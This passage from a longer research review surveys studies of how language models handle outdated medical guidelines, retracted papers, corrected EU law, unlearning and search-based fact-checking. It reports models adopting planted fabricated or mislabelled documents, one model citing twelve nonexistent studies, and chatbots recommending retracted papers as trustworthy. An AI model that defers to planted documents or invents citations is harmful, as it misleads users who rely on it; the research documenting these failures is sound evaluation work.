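Guan and colleagues examined a failed search about follow-up after drug treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The system found the right Spanish guideline from 2022 but still answered incorrectly. The researchers blame conflicts with other retrieved documents, but the system may simply never have read the recommendation it needed. The search record contains only the guideline's abstract, which gives no follow-up schedule, and snippets from search results.

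Retrieval also did little for a small model in a test of cancer staging. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,992 cases that experts had checked against current guidelines. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 57.6% to 59.6%, but the share of cases in which both the answer and its reasoning were correct fell from 50.7% to 47.2%. Without retrieval, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. Staging is difficult even with up-to-date knowledge, so these scores don't measure outdated beliefs alone.

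The same study contains a real example of an outdated answer key. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines, and its accuracy on lung cancer cases with up-to-date answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older lung cancer test whose key they describe as largely outdated. A developer who relied on the older test would have concluded that the training made the model worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on that test, so either it mostly gave superseded answers or more of the key is still valid than the researchers believe.

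Retrieving an outdated document can make a model's answers worse. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one outdated document per question, and it changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right. The documents contained little more than a year and a recommended treatment. In the harshest version of the test, the prompt labelled the old advice "most current" and instructed the model to follow it over prior knowledge, so any model that complied would answer incorrectly. When the researchers removed both the label and the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B still changed 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 2.5 7B changed 37%. Restoring only the instruction raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

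When Ahmed and colleagues told six Llama and Qwen models to follow an up-to-date document, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. But the models also followed outdated documents so often that they seem to have been deferring to the document rather than assessing the evidence.

Telling models when the old advice had stopped applying helped much more than giving them dates alone. For 50 reversals, the researchers changed only the date on which the model had to answer, not the old document it was given. A perfect model would follow the document before the change and disregard it afterwards. With dates alone, Qwen 2.5 72B did this for 6 reversals and Llama 3.1 70B for 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen did so for all 50 and Llama for 47. This method suits guidelines that an organisation has formally replaced. It would not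 have helped with the LEAP trial in February 2015, because nobody had yet withdrawn any advice because of the trial.

### When the model receives the new evidence

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) removed the search problem by giving models the relevant evidence. Its test set, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, drawn from the guideline series of Guan and colleagues. For each change, a model received the earlier recommendation, evidence from the updated guideline and the year of each, and had to write the updated recommendation.

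GPT-5 graded the responses on three points. A response recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation, and fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part. For example, if the 2017 peanut guidelines were one of the items, a response that advised introducing peanut early to high-risk infants but left out allergy testing would recognise the revision without fully incorporating it. The table shows six of the fourteen models.

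| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The gap between recognition and full incorporation was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, and 26 to 37 points for the open models. Repetition of the old advice explains little of this gap. Qwen3-4B, the model studied in most detail, fell short of full incorporation in 41.5% of its responses but retained outdated content in only 5.9%. Most of its failures were omissions, partial updates and errors of detail, such as the wrong group of patients or the wrong strength of recommendation.

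Two surgeons checked 300 responses and judged that 52.0% fully incorporated the revision, compared with 57.3% in GPT-5's grading. They judged 61 of the other 144 responses clinically wrong and 83 incomplete but still consistent with the new guidance. Their check was important because GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions it used in grading.

Qwen3-4B kept old content most often when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of responses), widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%) or narrowed that group (9.2%). In these cases much of the old sentence remains valid, which may make the outdated part easier to miss. The rate was lowest, at 3.0%, for entirely new recommendations, where there was little old advice to retain.

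Replacements, in which new advice takes the place of old advice on the same question, are the type of revision most like a finding that overturns consensus. Only 73 of the 1,709 revisions were replacements. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, the lowest share of any type. This ranking is tentative because the overall variation between types could be due to chance.

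Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses, and mixtures of incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, as one would expect if most failures were omissions. In FutureBench, a similar instruction made models adopt more false answers. ChronoEvo could not test for that effect, because its new evidence was always genuine.

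The high recognition rates also don't show that a fact-checker would accept a surprising trial. The prompt contained a request for an update and evidence from an official guideline, so the task didn't require judging whether the old advice was wrong.

### Judging new evidence before the guideline changes

In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) gave two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the 2021 version of a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In August 2025, the models had to find new evidence and propose changes to the guideline. The guideline committee published its own revision that October, with 30 substantive changes. With half credit for partial matches, o4-mini-high's proposals matched 40% of these changes and Gemini's matched 36.7%.

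The models may never have found the evidence for the changes they missed, so these misses are not necessarily false rejections. Gemini found one of the 26 publications that the committee newly cited, and o4-mini-high found three.

When the models found new evidence, they tended to overstate it. They often described modest benefits as practice-changing, and Gemini in particular presented treatments with only early-stage results as standard. For example, the models predicted that a drug combination containing brentuximab vedotin would replace the established chemotherapy, but the committee kept both as options. A committee can be too cautious, so its decision doesn't prove the models wrong. But o4-mini-high also cited 12 studies that do not exist.

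## Tests on retracted papers and corrected texts

Retractions pose the same difficulty for a model as the withdrawn advice on peanuts, because the original text stays in circulation and the retraction notice is a short, separate document. A model's training data may omit the notice or include it without a clear link to the claim.

### How much retracted science is in training text

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma training collection, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, using their titles and years. About 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, were in peS2o. In health and biology the share was 48%. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

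Not all of these papers contain false findings. Of the matched papers' retraction notices, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 11% plagiarism, 10% duplicate publication and 7% falsified or fabricated data. A plagiarised finding may well be correct, since someone else may have reported it first.

Later papers add to the problem by repeating the claim. In a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Most had few, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. An earlier count, cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026), found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. The rest give a model more text supporting the claim to learn from. Retraction does reduce citations, though. Mohasel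 Arjomandi found that retracted biomedical papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers before the retraction, but only about half as many two years after it.

A warning next to the claim may not be enough either. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) treats a citation as corrected if the Wikipedia article mentions the retraction. It cautions that this standard assumes a human reader, and that a model trained on the page may still learn the claim.

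### What models remember about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs, so the training data had a good chance of including the retractions. Even so, in 82% of cases OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B answered that the article had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

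All three models identified the same 14 retractions, where chance agreement would have produced fewer than one, so they had some information about which papers had been retracted. But when a model correctly reported a retraction and gave detailed reasons, the reasons were usually wrong. When it missed one, its explanation was often that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. An abstract written before the retraction would not contain such a sign, so the right answer was that the text could not settle the question, but the prompt allowed only yes or no.

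Thelwall also gave the models the full texts of 34,070 valid articles from eight journals. They wrongly declared an article retracted only 55 times. GPT OSS made 40 of these errors and Gemma made 15. The errors were 0.11% of the usable answers, although nearly half of all answers were missing or in the wrong format. When the models received only titles and abstracts, they made 28 such errors.

Almost all the errors were therefore false acceptances. A program that always answered "not retracted" would also make only this kind of error, so the pattern doesn't show that the models could tell sound papers from unsound ones. The models answered "not retracted" for about 85% of the retracted articles and more than 99.9% of the valid ones, so this answer is only weak evidence that a paper is valid. It multiplies the odds of retraction by about 0.85 (the likelihood ratio). If a tenth of the papers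 in a reference list were retracted, a "not retracted" answer would lower the probability of retraction for any one of them from 10% to 8.6%.

Whether the models wrongly accept or wrongly reject articles also depends on the question. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked the same models whether the articles from the eight journals contained clear errors in their research methods. GPT OSS answered "yes" for 58% to 95% of the articles, depending on the journal, and Gemma for at least 97%. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the alleged errors did not exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two looked like plausible problems with the methods. A fact-checker built on this question would reject most articles, instead of accepting nearly all of them as it would with the first question.

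Chatbots can also falsely declare papers retracted much more often than in Thelwall's test. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 of his valid papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation, which would make them more likely to wrongly reject a correct finding by a discredited author, whatever the evidence for it.

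Models rarely warn that a paper has been retracted when the prompt doesn't ask about retraction. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that when the researchers asked about individual claims from such papers, the model judged them true or partly true almost two-thirds of the time.

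### Corrected law, with and without labels

These failures have at least two possible explanations. A model may repeat the old claim even though it has information about the correction, or it may have no information about which version is valid. Gracia separated the two using texts from European Union law instead of science. When a published EU act contains an error, the EU issues a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct wording, but leaves the original publication unchanged. Like a retraction, a corrigendum is a separate document, but it also supplies a replacement, so a model can choose between two versions.

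Gracia first asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections, without showing them any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the remaining answers, 45% gave the erroneous version. For example, all five models answered that a safety test for plastics in contact with food was optional, as in the regulation's original text, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. Only one answer in the whole test was that the model did not know.

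The models then received both passages side by side and had to select the one that applied. Gracia showed each pair in both orders and with three amounts of information.

| Information shown with the two passages | Chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the act and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus the date of each version and a label for the original or the corrigendum | 92.9% |

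The 53% was close to chance. Without labels, the four larger models picked the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases, and they chose the same version in both orders for 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, they chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and they chose the same version in both orders for 235 of the 236 pairs. The fifth and smallest model, Mistral 7B, reached only 65% with labels.

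The models mostly chose by position, whereas a model that favored the original wording would have picked it in both positions. When labels identified the corrected version, the models chose it 91% of the time even on questions they had earlier answered with the erroneous one. Without the labels, they lacked provenance, meaning information about where a text comes from, when it dates from and whether something has replaced it.

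The result may not carry over to famous scientific claims. Few people discuss the wording of an annex on food packaging, so the models may not have learned either version well enough to favour it. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested were least likely to follow a changed answer key when it contradicted facts they had learned well. The labelled task was also easy, because the models were told in the prompt that one version came from a corrigendum and the label showed which. A surprising new paper has no such label. In the medical tests of Ahmed and colleagues, models also followed outdated advice that was falsely labelled "most current", so such labels help only if they are accurate.

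The study has other limits. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, wrote the questions and made nearly all the readings and judgements, and a law student reviewed only a few examples. The study included no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correction. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument used in the study and sells related tools, although Gracia did publish the failed checks and the predictions that turned out wrong.

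In one of those failed predictions, Gracia expected a model trained on legal texts, including uncorrected EU acts, to prefer the erroneous wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model. The audit therefore shows that uncorrected texts are in the training data, but not that they caused the wrong answers. The experiment placed labels only in the prompt, so it did not test their effect in training data.

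### Removing a claim from a trained model

Retraining a large model after every retraction would be very expensive. In machine unlearning, a cheaper approach, developers adjust a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular content. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether this removes a claim or only the answers to the questions used in the adjustment.

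One of their test sets contains 141 claims from 91 papers in Dolma that journals later retracted. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. The researchers split the questions into two groups covering the same claims. They trained a model to forget the answers to the first group and then tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims themselves, accuracy should have fallen on the second group too.

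The table shows results for two methods. Gradient difference makes the answers in the first set less probable while training the model to keep its answers to other questions. Negative preference optimization trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, and the version here also trains it on answers to keep. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

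| Model and method | First set (trained to forget) | Second set (same claims) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, negative preference optimization | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
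| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimization | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

In most rows, the forgetting was largely limited to the questions used in training. After gradient difference, OLMo's accuracy halved on the first set but fell by only six points on the second, so a user who phrased the question differently would usually still get the retracted claim. Forgetting spread fully in only one case, where Llama also lost almost 14 points of general knowledge.

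Even that case may not be real forgetting. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two sets, Llama's accuracy on the set it was trained to forget fell to 1.8%. A model that had lost the claims would still get some true-or-false and multiple-choice questions right by chance. Llama may instead have learned to avoid the correct options or to answer in an unusable form.

Paul and colleagues tested only small models and a small set of retracted papers, so larger models might behave differently. Even when unlearning works, a model that has forgotten a claim cannot warn users that the supporting paper was withdrawn, and it has no stored information to weigh against that paper if a user supplies it.

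### Predicting retractions and finding errors

A fact-checker could also try to recognise an unreliable paper before any retraction notice exists. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a model to predict from a biomedical paper's title, abstract and metadata whether a journal would retract it. They collected 12,192 papers from PubMed and added citation-based ratings of the authors, institutions and journals. They used a larger model to write an explanation for each known outcome, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce both the verdict and the explanation.

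Pub-Guard-LLM reached an average F1 score of 76.2 on a general test set and four sets of papers about cancers left out of its training. The best of the other systems scored 66.9. Much of the advantage came from added reputation ratings, without which Pub-Guard-LLM scored 66.5. An analysis that compared its verdicts on papers with similar content found signs of bias against low-ranked journals for 46% of the test papers. Reputation is a poor basis for judging findings that overturn consensus, since a correct one can appear in a minor journal.

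Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having the system check each paper's claims against related, unretracted articles. They reasoned that a claim without support in existing publications might be controversial and at risk of retraction. But a correct finding that overturns the consensus also lacks such support. The number of detected bias cases fell by 81.5%, but the F1 score also fell, to 49.9, which shows that agreement with existing literature was a poor guide to which papers journals had retracted. The published scores don't show whether the system rejected more valid papers or missed more retracted ones, so we can't conclude from them that it penalised novelty.

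The F1 scores are also a poor guide to everyday use, because 22% to 39% of the papers in the test sets were retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that journals retracted only 0.041% of them between February 2024 and October 2026. Suppose a tool catches three-quarters of future retractions and wrongly flags 5% of other papers. Among a million papers, 410 of which will be retracted, it would flag about 310 correctly and 50,000 wrongly. Because retractions are so rare, citations to retracted work are also a weak signal. Papers that cite such work are retracted more often, but only 9 of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references in Mohasel Arjomandi's study were later retracted.

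A checker that looks for the error itself doesn't have to rely on reputation. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and has several copies of the model examine them, found 89.7%. In one paper, the tool constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the model had accepted in the single pass.

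This is a large improvement on the models in Thelwall's follow-up, which flagged errors almost everywhere. However, the test included no error-free papers, so it could not measure false alarms. Authors who used an earlier version before submitting to two conferences found it helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other rated its comments as mostly or entirely factual. Common complaints included outdated knowledge and correct proofs being marked as wrong. The method can also detect only errors that are visible in the text, and fabricated data may not leave any.

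### Whether chatbots with search flag retractions

If a journal has already retracted a paper, a system with web access can look up the notice. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested whether nine free tools did so (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each of 15 retracted papers, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. A tool got full marks for a paper only if all five answers were right.

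ChatGPT 5 did best, with full marks on 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7 and Gemini and ChatGPT 4 with 6 each. Three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get full marks on any. In the overviews and article lists, SciSpace included 8 of the retracted papers without a warning, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on out-of-date databases. The strict scoring counted descriptions such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. Paid versions of the tools may do better.

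A chatbot that rarely relies on retracted papers may be failing to find them rather than screening them out. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper a question referred to, so DeepSeek may simply have failed to find the papers.

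A copy of an MIT Technology Review report in the AI Incident Database describes a June 2025 test with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, its own web searches and the Retraction Watch database, and in a later test it cited only 5. This fits Gracia's result, since the tool improved when its makers supplied the missing information. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes that developers evaluate AI systems for science partly with a score that penalises citing retracted work without a warning.

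The problem still existed in October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how a protein called TIGIT regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted the paper in July 2024 for falsified data. In a second example, it recommended a study of soy labels and taste that had been retracted in 2017. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but in both the user explicitly asked for trustworthy research.

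Retraction data in a search index also can't help when the user supplies the paper and the system does not search. Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that a PDF saved before the retraction carries no sign of it. When Tay uploaded copies with "RETRACTED" stamped on them, the systems often missed the stamp.

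## Fact-checkers that search the literature

Search lets a fact-checker find results published after its model's training cutoff, and on average it makes the checker much more accurate. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, asked models 144 questions with fast-changing answers, on subjects such as sport, finance and politics. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. But a new scientific finding is often supported by one paper while the older view is supported by many, and most steps between the search and the verdict can favour the view with more papers.

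### From a text to a verdict

Ai and colleagues built a system called ProClaim to test how a fact-checker should collect evidence. Suppose that in February 2015, just after the LEAP trial, such a system received the claim that eating peanut early protects high-risk infants from peanut allergy.

A fact-checker for whole articles first splits the text into single claims. ProClaim starts with one claim and divides it into up to five parts to check separately. If a part loses a qualification, such as the infants' age or level of risk, the system searches for evidence on a different claim, and the older literature may contain plenty of it.

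A language model then writes queries for PubMed and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Simple systems keep only the top few results. If the LEAP paper and 40 older papers matched a query equally well and the system kept five of them at random, it would have a 12% chance of keeping the LEAP paper. Ranking the papers by citations would lower that chance, because a new paper has hardly any.

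Next, a smaller model extracts the relevant statements from each paper and marks them as supporting, opposing or neutral. ProClaim can also request more papers from Semantic Scholar that are similar to those that support the claim and unlike those that only oppose it. This step can help when only one paper supports the claim, by finding others like it, but only if the first search found that paper.

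A scoring program then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or the search should continue, for up to four rounds. Ai and colleagues trained it to prefer collections of papers that agree with each other. In the training data, they treated papers as conflicting only if equal numbers supported and opposed the claim. One trial against nine older papers therefore counted as settled, and a program trained this way may stop searching there. If the search has found fewer than three papers, it continues until the last round, so a first report on a question nobody else has studied can't end the search early.

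Finally, the main model reads the collected statements and chooses a verdict, using definitions that the researchers wrote into its prompt.

### When an empty search counts as refutation

Ai and colleagues tested these systems on 718 claims from five expert databases in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. The databases supported 403 and refuted 315. In the version without search, the prompt defines a claim as refuted if the model's knowledge contradicts it or if no known experimental evidence substantiates it, but lets the model answer "uncertain" if its knowledge is insufficient.

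The prompts for systems with search lack that second option. Under these prompts, a system that finds nothing relevant must answer "refute".

The 85 claims from nuclear physics show the effect most clearly. Each states that an atomic nucleus has a particular long-lived excited state. Of these, 77 are correct and concern states discovered in 2015 or later, and the other 8 concern reported states that later turned out not to exist. The correct claims did not need a minimum number of supporting papers, unlike those in two of the biology sets. The table gives the shares of right answers and abstentions, and the rest count as wrong. FIRE is an existing fact-checker built around search, and Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents.

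| System | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five abstracts | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five abstracts | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| FIRE | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Codex | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always abstained, which was reasonable for facts it had not learned. Given five abstracts, it was wrong on more than half of the 85 claims. Gemini, also given five abstracts, was wrong on about 68. Only 8 of the claims were false, so at least 60 of Gemini's errors must have been rejections of true claims. Poor search results probably caused many of these. The researchers used a shorter query for this test because searching for the full sentence had found no paper for 83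 of the claims.

Not all the systems that searched repeatedly did better. FIRE made as many errors as Gemini, while Claude Code and Codex mostly abstained even though they had the same definitions. ProClaim judged about half of the claims correctly and few incorrectly. A thorough search can therefore limit the damage from the rule, but ProClaim processed far more text per claim than most of the others.

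These claims are not reversals, since a newly found nuclear state need not contradict any accepted view. Ai and colleagues had also made the set harder by removing any claims a small model could reliably judge from memory. The errors still show how fact-checkers can misjudge recent results that little has been written about, and most findings that overturn a consensus are like this at first.

Across all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73%, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex. Simple retrieval did poorly in biology too. On 406 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had cited. When it read five abstracts from a search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases, the model returned "refute" too often.

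Finding no support for a claim is strong evidence against it only if the search would probably have found support had the claim been true. Suppose a search finds independent support for 95% of true claims that are decades old and 5% of false ones. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 19, which lowers a claim from even odds to a probability of 5%. A correct result published last week rarely has independent support yet. If the search would find none for 99% of correct new results and all false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.99, and the probability stays at about 50%. A rule that returns "refuted" in both cases does not account for this difference.

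### Why corroboration still matters

The same rule is much more useful against invented evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research systems, which plan a series of searches, collect notes and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a language model invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it. One set described a feature of the chemistry program Gaussian 23 that supposedly made simulations at least 17.3% more accurate, and cited an invented review and survey.

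Five models with web search then checked every document. They were prompted to mark a document as "mis" (fabricated, hallucinated or unsupported) if they could not corroborate its central claim from memory or by searching. The researchers kept only the documents that all five models marked "mis", which left 5,933.

The rule carried little risk here because the researchers knew the documents were invented. They did not report how often the five models would reject a genuine new paper. A correct first report could easily fail the same test, because the model's memory would not contain the result and no second laboratory would have had time to repeat it. The paper itself could count as a real source, but only if the search found it and the model counted it as support for the paper's own claim.

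Zhu and colleagues used a stricter standard for the false conclusions. People checked all 100 and did not accept a failed web search as proof that a conclusion was false. They required either an authoritative source that directly contradicted it or a record complete enough to show that the thing it described did not exist. For example, a full list of a program's commands could rule out an invented command, but no such list exists for everything that laboratories have discovered.

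The researchers then added the documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each run with three different models. No report adopted a false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more made little difference, with rates of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. A single paper can therefore change a report's conclusion, at least when few other sources address its claim directly. This could help the first paper to report a correct finding, but it also leaves the systems with little protection against a fabricated paper.

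The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report. Systems that saw the documents early may have had a chance to find contrary evidence in later searches.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a milder rule on one of the two systems. The system had to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it, and to qualify, mark as uncertain or leave out claims with weaker support. This lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Under this rule, the system does not have to call an uncorroborated claim false, and a genuine first report could count as a primary source. An invented paper can look like a primary source too, which may be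 one reason the protection was only partial.

### Failing to find and failing to use

When a system that searches the literature gives an outdated answer, it may have missed the new source or found it and still answered wrongly. To tell these failures apart, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search results contained the necessary information. They then gave the model only the correct sources and asked again. If it answered correctly, they put the other documents back. If it then failed again, those documents had evidently distracted it.

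The models failed to use the evidence more often than they failed to find it. Failure to use it occurred in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, while a poor query or a missing source played a part in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because both problems can affect the same question. The reviewed failures exclude cases where the answer key was wrong, usually because it was out of date.

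The researchers also built fixed sets of documents for the same questions. Some added documents were outdated, and others answered a slightly different question. The hardest sets also included fabricated claims and old pages with new dates. The table shows accuracy when a model read all the documents at once and when it first filtered them for relevance and reliability.

| Documents added to the correct ones | GPT-5.4-mini, reads all | GPT-5.4-mini, after filtering | Qwen3.8-27B, reads all | Qwen3.8-27B, after filtering |
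|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Also fabricated or redated, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Also fabricated or redated, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

Outdated documents alone lowered the models' scores by only about six points, so old text does not always override new text when both are present. Filtering helped substantially against fabricated and redated documents but not against ordinary outdated ones. The latest valid source is usually right on the questions tested, but in science a model can't settle a dispute by choosing the newest paper, since many surprising new results are wrong.

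Some systems find the right page but never open it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, including 62 from US drug labels. On 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an old page on PayPal's site.

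When Luna used its own search tool, it answered from the short previews in the search results 54% of the time. In a controlled test of seven set-ups with identical search results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Harder questions or weaker models could explain part of that gap. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about sports. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of them when it had to find the relevant page itself, but none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 even with the page in its prompt.

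Language models can be harder to correct when they are confident in an error. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to judge political and other public claims without giving them evidence. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. Accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of the confident errors, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors but 67% of the errors where its verdicts had varied. False evidence could be more persuasive than accurate evidence. Llama 3 8B corrected 31% of its confident errors when given accurate evidence, but abandoned 70% of its confident correct verdicts when given false evidence.

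These models are older or smaller than the best current ones, and the claims were not about science. Still, models are likely to make confident errors of this kind about a finding that overturns consensus, because it contradicts a claim that appeared many times in the training text.

### Weighing papers by citations

A fact-checker could weight papers by their influence or methods instead of counting them equally. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this on high-temperature superconductivity, in which certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists still disagree about why this happens. The researchers took 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it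 supported each of nine possible mechanisms. It found support for at least one in 5,446 papers.

Cheng and colleagues then adjusted each score for the paper's citations and the age of its methods. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the formula is:

adjusted score = support score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of method in years)

The formula averages over all the methods a paper uses. Age refers to the method, so a new paper gains nothing from being new if its method is old. If two papers have the same support score, an older one with 1,000 citations and a fifty-year-old method counts almost 70 times as much as a recent one with 2 citations and a ten-year-old method. A paper without citations gets zero weight. In medicine, the formula would also heavily discount randomised trials, which have been in use since the 1940s.

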